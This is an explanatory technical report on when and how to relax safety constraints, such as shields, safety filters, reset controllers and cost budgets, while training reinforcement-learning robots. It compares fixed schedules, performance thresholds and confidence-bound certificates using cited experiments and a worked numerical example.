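# Time-Based and Evidence-Based Schedules for Relaxing Safety Constraints During Training

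## The constraint, the learner and the decision to loosen

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, called the learner, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single delivery flight by a drone. Over many episodes, the learner adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more reward. To find out what earns reward, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are still unknown. On a physical machine, exploration can break equipment or injure people.

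Engineers often train the learner under a constraint, a hand-written restriction on what it may do or how much harm it may cause. Software that stops a drone from flying at a wall is a constraint, and so is a technician with a hand on the stop button. As the policy improves, someone has to decide when to release the constraint, which means removing it or loosening it by one step. A time-based rule schedules the release by the clock or the number of training steps, while an evidence-based rule makes it depend on a measurement of the policy.

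### Reward, cost and budget

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward when it occurs. Such penalties rarely provide guarantees, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a fast delivery earns enough to outweigh an occasional crash, the highest-scoring policy will sometimes crash.

The usual alternative keeps the two quantities apart. A Markov decision process is a model of a task made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, where those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the learner's problem in its standard form:

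maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is the expected total reward over an episode, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. The expectations average over chance events and starting positions. Cost can be anything an engineer can count, such as seconds spent in a hazard zone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple cost of 1 when the learner enters an unsafe state, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so C(π) is the probability that an episode ends in failure. With no constraint in force, that probability is the policy's unsupervised failure rate, and d is the tolerance, the highest such rate that the people responsible accept.

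A common method turns the budget into an adjustable penalty. The algorithm maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). It raises the weight λ whenever the estimated cost exceeds the budget, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI*.

Because the budget limits only an average, it still permits rare catastrophic failures in individual episodes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* and instead require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. That requirement suits tasks for which engineers have a trustworthy worst-case model, but it may be impossible to meet elsewhere. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone that cannot rule out a collision with other aircraft if those behave erratically enough. A release rule that relies on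 test episodes also needs a positive tolerance because no finite number of failure-free episodes proves a failure rate of zero.

### Shields, resets, budgets and supervisors

A shield checks each action that the policy proposes and blocks or replaces those it classes as unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the computation. An engineer first writes a model of the environment that keeps only the features relevant to safety, and marks the unsafe states. Before training starts, a program then works out the risk of every action a in every state s:

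risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to s′, and m(s′) is the smallest chance, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the steps that remain. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. Suppose that when a drone flies north from a certain square, the wind has a 5% chance of blowing it into a building, and that the drone can stay clear from every other square it might reach. The risk of flying north is then 0.05, so the shield permits it if δ = 0.05 but not if δ = 0.03.

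A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely but replaces an unsafe choice with a fallback, such as braking. Each replacement is called an intervention. If no action passes the safety test, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield offers the least risky ones.

An engineer loosens a shield by raising δ, which limits the risk of each action on the assumption that the learner will act as cautiously as possible from the next step on. The risk over a whole episode can therefore exceed δ. In a thought experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a learner passes through four states, and in each it can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. A shield with a 10% threshold permits the dangerous action every time, because perfect caution afterwards would keep the total risk at 10%. A learner that takes the dangerous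 action at all four steps fails in about 34% of episodes. The shield's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model lists a hazardous state as harmless, the shield will let the learner enter it.

Robots that move continuously use a safety filter, which is closely related to a shield and which this report treats as one. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train teams of flying robots with a safety filter. For each pair of robots, and for each robot and obstacle, the filter computes a margin h, the distance between them minus a required separation. It limits how fast h can shrink to a fixed multiple of h's current value, so an approach slows as the gap closes. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter executes the one closest to the policy's proposed action.

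Reset controllers act on states instead of actions. In Turchetta and colleagues' scheme, an automatic teacher has a set of trigger states around the dangerous ones. When the learner enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a safe state, and the learner receives no reward for that step. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task. They compare this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who starts with training wheels, then rides with a parent ready to catch them, then rides alone in knee guards.

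The cost budget d can itself be the constraint that people loosen. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start training with a budget far below the target and raise it step by step. They had observed that low budgets usually went with smaller bursts of cost during training.

The last kind of constraint is a person. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human oversee a learner on Atari games for four hours and block catastrophic moves, then trained a program to imitate the human's decisions. When the class of catastrophes was simple, this method prevented all of them. In the robot experiments of *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a single operator takes over when failure is imminent but still recoverable, such as when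 a misaligned gripper begins to release a plate. The operator controlled roughly 15–20% of the recorded steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

### Reasons to loosen and reasons to wait

One reason to loosen a constraint is that hand-written rules tend to be too cautious. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in wind with δ set at 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The zero-risk shield (δ = 0) forced the drone onto a long detour around a building, which lowered its final reward. With either looser shield, the drone flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. A shield can also become too strict when the world changes. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a shield may block useful behaviour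 once its assumptions fail.

A related reason to loosen the constraint is to let the learner explore more. A learner that never comes near danger has less experience to generalise from, and the constraint may rule out the best policy.

Enforcing constraints also takes labor, computing time and equipment. Human supervision demands constant vigilance, and Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, names fatigue, slow reactions and high cost as limits on how long and how widely people can train robots this way. The share of human-controlled steps fell in the gripper experiments, but that does not remove the burden, because an operator who intervenes once an hour still has to watch for the whole hour. Automatic constraints take computing time. For a team of 20 robots, the joint filter of Gadipudi and colleagues needs 16.9 milliseconds per decision,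 a third of the time available, while the policy alone needs 0.6 milliseconds per robot. The filter also needs every robot's position and proposed action in one place. Some constraints work only in the laboratory. Turchetta and colleagues mention motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions during training but will not be there afterwards.

Oh and colleagues dispute the first of these reasons. They prove that a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action could take the learner out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever, does not reduce final performance. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary tasks also converges with the filter, and the filtered policy performs as well as the best policy that never fails. They therefore advise training and deploying with the most permissive filter available, and never removing it. The theorem is consistent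 with the drone result, because the drone earned more by accepting a small risk, which a policy that may never fail cannot do. But it narrows the case for loosening, since engineers who can build a nearly perfect filter and keep it running permanently gain little by removing it. The case is much stronger where the filter is crude, where a person does the filtering, or where the constraint cannot be kept in deployment.

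Releasing the constraint early is dangerous because the constraint hides the consequences of unsafe actions from the learner. If the policy proposes flying straight at an obstacle and the filter substitutes a swerve, the learner records the proposal followed by a good outcome, and many algorithms will come to rate the proposal highly. The learner also gets no experience of near-collisions, because the filter prevents them. Gadipudi and colleagues identify both effects, and one policy they trained behind the filter with a widely used algorithm collided in 98% of episodes without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns that a learner may grow dependent on its filter, though this does no harm if the filter stays in place.

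A good task score is weak evidence that a policy is safe. In the robot trials of *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), policies completed about 80% of their tasks both with and without a safety filter, but without it the robots spent 56% of the time in an unsafe state.

### Two risks and three rules

A release decision involves two separate risks. The first is harm during training while the constraint is in force, which depends mostly on the constraint. A sound shield prevents damage even when the policy is very bad, but a fairly good policy may still do damage if the shield has gaps. The second risk is harm after release, which depends on the policy alone. The unsupervised failure rate measures this second risk. If training continues after release, the learner explores without the constraint to block its mistakes, and its failure rate can change with every update.

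Researchers distinguish safety during training from safety afterwards in several ways. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, seek guarantees both for training and for deployment without the intervention mechanism. Vignola and colleagues note that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes satisfy the budget only once learning has converged, so they require C(π) ≤ d to hold for the policy used in every training episode. Turchetta and colleagues prove a separate condition for each risk. Training is safe if the trigger states surround the unsafe ones, so that the learner cannot reach an unsafe state without being rescued. The final policy is safe if the expected number of rescues per episode plus the expected number of failures stays within the tolerance. In effect, each rescue is counted as a failure, because after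 release the learner can fail wherever the teacher used to save it.

Postponing release usually lowers the second risk if the policy is still improving, but it prolongs supervision. Release rules differ in the information they use to set the time of release. Here, k is the number of training episodes so far, p(k) is the policy's unsupervised failure rate after k episodes, and ε is the tolerance.

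A fixed schedule depends on the count alone:

release when k ≥ N

The people in charge choose N before training, and nothing the learner does changes it. N can also be a number of hours or training steps.

A performance threshold depends on a measured score S(k), such as the average reward or the share of recent episodes without an intervention:

release at the first k for which S(k) ≥ s

The rule does not account for sampling error. If the score is the share of clean episodes, 10 clean episodes out of 10 give the same score as 1,000 out of 1,000.

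The third rule requires a certificate, a statement that the unsupervised failure rate is below the tolerance, with a stated chance of being wrong. It depends on an upper confidence bound U(k), a figure that testers calculate from test episodes by a method that gives a value below the true p(k) with probability at most α, often 5%:

release at the first k for which U(k) ≤ ε

By Gao and colleagues' calculation, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure. That confidence level applies to a single test of a frozen policy, one that is not updated during or after the test. Repeated testing needs a further correction.

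When a constraint has several levels, like Sootla and colleagues' rising budget, any of the three rules can govern each step to the next level, and N, s or ε can differ between steps.

### A running example

An invented robot makes it possible to compare the rules in numbers. It trains behind a shield that blocks every harmful action, and the people responsible have set a tolerance of 1% failures per episode, so ε = 0.01. The robot may contain either of two learners, whose unsupervised failure rates after k episodes are:

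- fast learner: p(k) = 0.20 exp(−k/1000)
- slow learner: p(k) = 0.20 exp(−k/4000)

Without the shield, both robots would fail in 20% of episodes at the start of training. The fast learner reaches the 1% tolerance after about 3,000 episodes and the slow learner after about 12,000. The people running the training do not see these failure rates and do not know which learner they have. Neither robot causes harm while the shield is on, so counting accidents cannot distinguish them.

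## Fixed schedules: loosening after a set number of steps

With a fixed schedule, the team in the running example does not have to estimate the robot's failure rate. Before the first episode, the team chooses when loosening starts, when it ends and what curve it follows in between.

### Steps, lines and exponential curves

Let q(k) be the strength of the constraint in episode k, where 1 means fully in force and 0 means gone. Loosening starts at episode a and ends at episode b. The common forms are:

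- step: q(k) = 1 before episode N, and 0 from then on
- linear: q(k) = 1 − (k − a)/(b − a)
- exponential: q(k) = exp(−(k − a)/τ)

A step schedule can also lower q in several steps, for example by 0.25 every 1,000 episodes. In the exponential form, τ is the number of episodes in which q falls to 37% of its earlier value. The curve never reaches zero, so engineers cut it off at episode b. If loosening runs from episode 1,000 to episode 4,000 and τ is 1,000, q at episode 2,000 is 0.37 under the exponential schedule and 0.67 under the linear one. The exponential schedule therefore removes most of the protection early, when the policy is likely to be at its worst.

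For an adjustable constraint, such as a cost budget, q sets the position between the strict value and the loose one. For a shield that is either on or off, q is the probability that it is on. How often the program makes this random choice affects the chance that an unsafe action gets through. Suppose q = 0.9 and the policy proposes five unsafe actions in an episode. The chance that at least one gets through is 10% if the program chooses once per episode, but 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if it chooses separately for each action.

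Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed schedule to relax a constraint unrelated to safety. Their learner plays Crafter, an open-world game with 22 achievements to unlock. A language model picks out the actions that suit the current goal, and a mask blocks the rest. Because the language model can be wrong, the program makes a random draw for each blocked action and reopens it with a probability that follows a cosine curve. This probability falls from 1, where every action is available, to 0, where the mask applies in full, over the first 40% of training. It climbs back to 1 by the 80% mark and stays there.

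### Sudden and gradual removal in six grid tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared sudden with gradual removal of a shield. It used six grid tasks in which the learner sees only part of its surroundings. In one, a rover must cross the grid without running out of fuel, knowing its position and battery level only roughly. In another, the learner must get through a maze of traps, unsure exactly where it started. The other tasks are to reach a corner without meeting patrolling robots, to escape a faster robot, to catch a robot before it leaves the grid, and to collect valuable rocks while leaving dangerous ones.

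The shield works from a list of all the states the learner could be in, given what the learner has observed so far. It permits an action only if, whatever the learner observes next, some policy is still certain to avoid every bad state and reach the goal. To compute this, engineers need to know which moves are possible but not how probable they are.

The team trained learners for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes the actions from high-reward episodes more likely. One group had no shield and another had a permanent one. Two more groups had a full shield for the first 1,000 episodes. The team then removed it all at once for one of these groups, and for the other applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The violation counts below are averages over the six tasks, and an episode can contain at most one violation.

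| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent shield | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The learners in the sudden group could not violate the rules in their first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations fell in the remaining 4,000. That is a rate of 47%, compared with 63% for learners that never had a shield. The sudden group had evidently learned little about danger from its protected episodes. Carr and colleagues attribute this to the learner's reliance on the shield. Under gradual removal, the learner sometimes suffers the consequences of an action that the shield would have blocked, while the shield still protects it the rest of the time.

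The early protection did increase reward, even after the shield was switched off suddenly. These tasks rarely give reward, and a learner that keeps crashing seldom finds the goal. In the maze, a policy that picks actions at random crashes after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it can't crash and reaches the goal after about 47 steps. Learners that had already found the goal with the shield kept getting more reward than those that had never had one.

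The figure of 27 makes gradual removal look better than it was, because the fading shield was still preventing violations part of the time. Carr and colleagues don't give the length of the fade, so readers can't work out how many of the 4,000 episodes ran without protection. The counts after learning are better evidence, if the probability had reached zero by then. The gradual group had 5 violations in that period against 502, which suggests that the policy itself had become much safer.

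Even so, under gradual removal the learner loses protection bit by bit and also loses the last of it later than under sudden removal. A sudden switch-off at episode 3,000 might have done better than one at episode 1,000, but the experiment did not test this. Both removal methods followed fixed schedules, and the experiment included no rule based on the learner's performance. The results therefore favour gradual over sudden removal but leave open whether fixed or performance-based schedules work better. Carr and colleagues have in mind cases where the shield is too cautious and where entering some of the states it guards against would be unfortunate but not critical.

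### One schedule, two learners

Suppose the team in the running example uses a similar design. The shield stays fully on until episode 1,000, fades in a straight line and is gone at episode 4,000. The program draws once per episode, so the chance of a failure in episode k is the chance that the shield is off multiplied by the policy's unsupervised failure rate:

expected failures = sum over k of (1 − q(k)) × p(k)

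At episode 2,500 the shield is off half the time. Without it, the fast learner fails 1.6% of the time and the slow learner 10.7%, so that episode adds 0.008 and 0.054 expected failures respectively. Over the whole fade, the fast learner is expected to fail about 20 times and the slow learner about 144.

At episode 4,000, the shield is gone for both learners. The fast learner now fails in 0.4% of episodes, which is within the 1% tolerance. The slow learner fails in 7.4%, and if it keeps training without the shield, it will cause about 250 more failures before it reaches the tolerance at around episode 12,000. The fast learner will cause fewer than four more failures, however long it trains.

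Other curves give different totals for the same 3,000 episodes:

| Schedule | Expected failures, fast learner | Expected failures, slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch-off at episode 1,000 | 70 | 329 |
| Exponential fade, τ = 1,000 | 33 | 207 |
| Linear fade | 20 | 144 |
| Sudden switch-off at episode 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last row looks best because the example assumes that both learners improve at the same pace with or without the shield. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, exposure to danger seems to have helped make the policy safe. A team that expects the same has a reason to accept some failures during the fade. But the table also shows that the number of failures under any schedule with some exposure depends heavily on which learner the robot contains.

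A fixed schedule controls exposure, the number of episodes run without a shield. The linear fade produces an average of 1,500 such episodes, whatever the learner does. Harm is exposure multiplied by the failure rate, which the schedule affects only through what the learner picks up during training.

The same problem affects the state of the policy at release. Suppose the failure rate starts at p₀ and falls as p₀ exp(−k/T), where T is 1,000 for the fast learner and 4,000 for the slow one. Release at episode N meets the tolerance ε only if

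N ≥ T × ln(p₀/ε)

With p₀ = 0.20 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so N must be at least 3T. For any N, a learner whose T is greater than N/3 will lose its shield too early. The schedule therefore bounds the risk after release only if the team knows the learning curve, or an upper limit on it, in advance. Setting N at 12,000 would cover both learners here, but the fast one would spend 9,000 unnecessary episodes behind the shield.

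A learner's failure rate may level off above the tolerance, in which case delaying the loosening won't make it safe enough. Pranger and Könighofer trained learners in a grid world where they could slip into lava. Without a shield, the learner settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

### A scheduled handover from a guide policy

*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule to pass control from a guide policy to a second policy that learns from scratch. The guide is trained on a million recorded steps per task and then frozen. In the four main tasks, two simulated robot hands pass or throw a ball while keeping the joints of an index finger within limits. Each episode lasts up to 75 steps and has a cost budget of 30.

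The schedule sets H, the maximum number of steps at the start of an episode during which the guide may act. H starts at 75 and falls linearly to zero at training iteration 40,000 of 100,000. For each episode, the program picks the handover step at random between 0 and H. Halfway through the schedule, H is about 38, so the handover comes after about 19 steps on average. At each step before the handover, the program estimates the future cost of each policy's proposed action. It normally executes the guide's action only if that action's estimated cost fits the remaining budget and is not much higher than the estimate for the new policy's action.

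Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the guide's involvement can push expected cost over budget, beyond any excess from the new policy itself. With their settings, the bound is (1 + 2e) × H/2, where e is the largest error in the cost estimates. When H is 75, the bound is at least 37.5, more than the entire budget for an episode, so the guarantee is weak early on. The bound shrinks to zero at the end of the handover, leaving only the new policy's own excess, which the theorem does not limit.

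They also compared schedules, running each one three times. Training was generally stable with straight-line and staircase schedules that used a random handover step, and the straight line ending at iteration 40,000 did well on all four tasks. Performance swung widely or dropped sharply under several schedules that used the same handover step for every episode in a stage. Keeping the guide involved throughout training did not consistently work as well as the shrinking schedules. The researchers argue that a random handover step helps because the new policy takes over at many different points, so the situations it meets change smoothly.

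The comparison also shows one way to work around an unknown learning curve. In simulation, the team could run the same tasks with schedules ending at 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 iterations and see which worked. A team with one physical robot and no simulator would have to choose one end point and accept the result.

### Loose first, strict later

Some researchers start the learner with a loose constraint and end with a strict one, the reverse of Sootla and colleagues' rising cost budget. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) compares this to training rescue workers, who have three minutes in icy water before hypothermia sets in. Trainees can practise in warmer water with a limit of 15 minutes, which their instructors gradually lower to three.

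In their method the cost budget d falls from a loose value to a strict one:

d = d_strict + w(x) × (d_loose − d_strict)

Here x is the fraction of training completed, and w falls from 1 to 0. They tried three curves:

- linear: w(x) = 1 − x
- exponential: w(x) = (e^(−x) − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−1))
- cosine: w(x) = cos(πx/2)

Halfway through training, w is 0.50 on the linear curve, 0.38 on the exponential and 0.71 on the cosine. The exponential curve tightens soonest. In a simulator with a wheeled robot, it added the least cost during training, and the cosine curve added the most. All three gave a higher final reward than training under the strict budget from the start. With an algorithm that adjusts a penalty weight, the gain was 20% to 600% for the linear schedule, 20% to 400% for the cosine and 10% to 300% for the exponential, depending on the task.

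A small grid puzzle shows both the benefit and a danger of these schedules. The learner has to reach a goal across a river and may step on at most five river tiles, the number the direct route requires. When this limit applied from the start, two standard algorithms learned to stand still, but with any of the three schedules they found the crossing. In a second version the limit was one tile, so the learner had to walk around the water. Without a schedule, the standard algorithms found the legal route. All three schedules led them to a policy that broke the final limit, because the learner kept a habit from the loose period after the limit tightened.

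Shperberg and colleagues also tested a rule that tightens the budget only once the learner's average reward and cost have settled and the cost is within the current budget. This rule solved the second puzzle. In the robot tasks, it raised reward by 40% to 900% over the strict budget, more than any fixed schedule did, with about as much extra cost during training as the linear schedule. These tests directly compare fixed and measurement-based schedules, which the shield-removal experiment did not do. But they concern tightening a constraint rather than loosening it, and the measurement-based rule's advantage in the robot tasks was in reward.

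A falling budget has one advantage over a fading shield. Since the schedule sets the permitted cost itself, people can cap the total in advance without knowing the learning curve. For a linear schedule over B episodes, Shperberg and colleagues prove that

total cost ≤ B × (d_loose + d_strict)/2 + slack

The proof is for Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and the slack allows for the overshoot of each update. This allowance can be very large because the formula divides it by (1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts each further step into the future. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, this multiplies the allowance by 10,000. The researchers also acknowledge that the algorithm often exceeds its budget in practice, with or without a schedule.

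Two more recent methods start with a loose budget because their means of enforcing it work badly early in training. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) train a second network to predict future cost and cut the reward when the prediction approaches the budget. The predictions are poor at first, so a strict budget would reduce the reward for harmless actions. To avoid this, they lower the budget linearly from 50 to 25 over the first 50 epochs (1.5 million of 10 million steps). Without the schedule, the learner earned less reward early on in an easier navigation task. In a harder one, its rewards were markedly lower and varied more between the three runs.

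Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, address the penalty weight λ. If the first policies cost far more than the budget allows, λ shoots up, overshoots and begins to swing. Their target cost therefore starts at the learner's current cost, c₀, and glides down to the budget. When the cost is steady at the outset, the formula reduces to

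r(t) = d + (c₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where t is training time and c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 100 and a budget of 25, the target is about 80 when ct = 1 and 28 when ct = 5. One measurement fixes the starting point, and after that only the clock matters. The whole method cut safety violations by up to 74%, but it also includes a new way of updating λ, so the schedule deserves only part of the credit.

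A shield can be switched on late for a similar reason. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) builds a shield from the learner's own model of its world, but that model is useless at first. If the untrained model labels every state unsafe, the shield stops the learner from gathering the experience that would correct the model. In the paper's grid world, the shield was off for 10 episodes, on for every third episode until episode 20, on for every second one until episode 30, and permanently on after that. Over the first 100 episodes, learners with this schedule earned consistently more reward than those with the shield on from the start. The test compared only reward, so it doesn't show how many extra violations the delay caused.

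These schedules suit simulators because they give the policy the most freedom early in training, when it performs worst. If the team in the running example left the shield off for the first 1,000 episodes, the fast learner would fail about 126 times and the slow one about 177 times. Those failures would be accidents on a real robot, but in a simulator they use some computing time and give the learner experience of danger that a strict constraint would withhold. This argument holds only if the simulator models the hazards accurately, because a learner that has explored the wrong dangers may still be unsafe on the real machine.

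### The case for a fixed schedule

Fixed schedules leave a lot to chance, but they are popular partly because they are convenient. The team has to choose only a few numbers, and it doesn't need to run test episodes or estimate how often the agent would fail without the shield.

Fixed schedules are also easy to reproduce. Shperberg and colleagues used the same fixed schedules for every task and algorithm, whereas their measured rule produced a different schedule in every run. Researchers comparing two learning algorithms have good reason to hold the schedule constant. With a fixed schedule, a team can also calculate its exposure beforehand, such as the 1,500 unshielded episodes of the linear fade, and plan staff and repairs around it.

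The strongest argument for a fixed schedule is that luck cannot bring the release forward. At the start of training, when both learners in the running example have a 20% failure rate, each has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten unshielded test episodes in a row. A rule that releases the shield after ten clean tests could release it that early, while a rule that waits for episode 12,000 could not. A minimum wait can also give slow-developing problems time to appear, which is one use of waiting periods in clinical trials.

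These advantages matter most when a team repeatedly trains the same kind of learner on the same task. The slowest earlier run gives a rough upper limit on T, and the team can set N some margin above it. The schedule then rests on evidence from other learners. If the team changes the task, the reward or the algorithm, the old learning curves may no longer apply, but the constraints will still loosen after N steps.

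## Performance thresholds: loosening when a score is reached

With a performance threshold, the team still picks a number before training, but the number is a score instead of a step count. A model that learns quickly can therefore lose its constraint earlier than one that learns slowly.

### Curriculum learning and a robot hand

Performance thresholds are common in curriculum learning, which trains a system on a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. Many curricula move to harder tasks once the system scores well enough on the current ones. Starting with easy tasks does not always help. Arora, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *When Does Curriculum Learning Help?*, derive a sufficient condition for a curriculum to improve generalisation, meaning performance on examples outside the training data.

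OpenAI used a curriculum with two thresholds to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The training took place in simulation. Because no simulator matches a real hand exactly, the researchers varied properties such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers, so that the policy would learn to cope with many possible hands. Their method, automatic domain randomization, adjusts how widely each property varies. Training starts in a single environment based on measurements of the physical robot, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) gives the steps that follow:

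1. Pick one property and one end of its range at random, and fix the property at that value. Draw the other properties from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy and count how many target positions it reaches in the episode, up to 50.
3. After 240 such results for the same end of the same range, take their average and clear the record.
4. If the average is at least 20, widen the range at that end by one step. If it is 10 or less, narrow it by one step. Otherwise leave it alone.

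With 240 results, chance has little effect on the average. A count between 0 and 50 has a standard deviation of at most 25, so the standard error of the average is at most 25/√240, or about 1.6. A policy whose true average is 15 would trigger a change in either direction only if the measured average were off by more than three standard errors.

The researchers also tested policies on the physical hand in a simpler task, turning a block, with ten trials per policy. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 targets, and the policy trained longest on automatically widened ranges averaged 32. But this curriculum made the task harder without removing any protection, and if it widened a range too soon, the hand dropped a simulated cube.

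### A teacher that switches between interventions

Turchetta and colleagues apply thresholds to reset controllers, which rescue a learner from trigger states near danger. In their method, CISR, an automatic teacher has an ordered list of these interventions:

1. The learner trains for a set number of steps under the first intervention.
2. The teacher runs the current policy under the same intervention. It estimates the average reward and the average number of rescues above the permitted number.
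3. If the reward is at or above one threshold and the excess rescues are at or below another, the teacher switches to the next intervention. Otherwise the current one stays.
4. The learner carries its policy over and trains for another block of steps. The cycle continues until the end of training.

A curriculum with one switch has four settings: two interventions and two thresholds. Turchetta and colleagues chose them by Bayesian optimisation. This method trains learners with one combination of settings and records their final reward. A statistical model then predicts the final reward for each untried combination, with a margin of uncertainty. The combination with the best optimistic prediction is tried next. The main experiment tried 14 combinations on ten learners each, for a total of 140 learners.

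That experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a flat pad. The surrounding ground is rugged and changes every episode, and the learner cannot sense its height above it. Both interventions keep the craft inside a funnel over the pad. If it crosses the edge, the teacher stops it and moves it back inside. One funnel is narrow and the other wide. The tuned curriculum started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one, so it did loosen the constraint. The results are averages over ten new learners, which flew without any intervention in the final test:

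| Training condition | Failures during training, per learner | Failures in the test | Successful landings in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned curriculum | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| No interventions | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |

The two test figures for the narrow funnel add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the narrow funnel led to success about 73% of the time and failure about 24% of the time.

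The interventions themselves account for the drop in training failures, since either funnel alone also kept the number below four. Switching between the funnels produced a better final policy than using either one alone, but that policy still failed in about one landing in ten, far too often for a team with a tolerance of 1%.

CISR used a performance threshold for the intermediate switch between funnels, but it removed each learner's last funnel after 1.5 million training steps, whatever the learner's score. The experiment didn't include a curriculum that switched funnels at a fixed time, so it doesn't show whether the thresholds did better than a well-chosen time would have.

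Tuning the thresholds on a physical machine would cause some accidents, because the program scored each combination by measuring the trained learners' reward with no interventions in force. Turchetta and colleagues suggest tuning in simulation or reusing a curriculum on different machines, and they have some evidence that reuse works. They applied the tuned curriculum to learners with noisy position sensors, which then failed in 10.5% of test landings, compared with 11.8% for similar learners trained without interventions.

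A second experiment suggests that the tuning matters a great deal. Learners had to cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into a lake. With the tuned curriculum, they succeeded in 96% of test episodes. An existing method used an untuned rule to choose interventions from each learner's own progress, without lessons from earlier learners, and reached only 57%. Learners did better when the intervention did not depend on their progress. Those that kept one gentle intervention throughout, which returned them to their previous position, reached 83% to 85%.

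### A safety budget under feedback control

Sootla and colleagues combine a schedule with a measurement. In their method, Simmer, people write a reference schedule of rising cost budgets, and a controller adjusts the actual budget according to the costs that the learner incurs. Let d_ref(k) be the reference budget in training round k, c(k) the measured cost and d(k) the actual budget. The basic update is

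e(k) = d_ref(k) − c(k)

u(k) = K_p × e(k) + K_i × (sum of recent values of e)

d(k + 1) = d(k) + u(k)

The program limits the size of u(k), so the budget can't jump. Engineers call this rule a PI controller because it has a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and an integral term, which responds to errors that persist. In one experiment, Sootla and colleagues set K_p to 0.01 and K_i to 0.005. Suppose the reference budget is 20 and the measured cost is 30, so the error is −10, and recent errors, including this one, add up to −40. Then u is 0.01 × (−10) + 0.005 × (−40) = −0.3, and the budget falls by 0.3. Unlike a single threshold, this rule responds to the size of the error and can tighten the budget as well as loosen it.

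The second version of Simmer uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. The budgets form a ladder, and the program can move down a rung, stay or move up. It receives these rewards:

| Measured cost | Down | Stay | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

When the cost is close to the budget, raising the budget gets the same reward as keeping it unchanged, so the design favours loosening. In the experiments, the program took the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so it could occasionally raise the budget right after a violation.

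The researchers tested both versions on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright while avoiding a range of forbidden angles. Each version broke the limit in fewer episodes than the same algorithm without a changing budget. The PI controller did better than Q-learning, but it had an advantage because people had already decided when the reference budget should rise.

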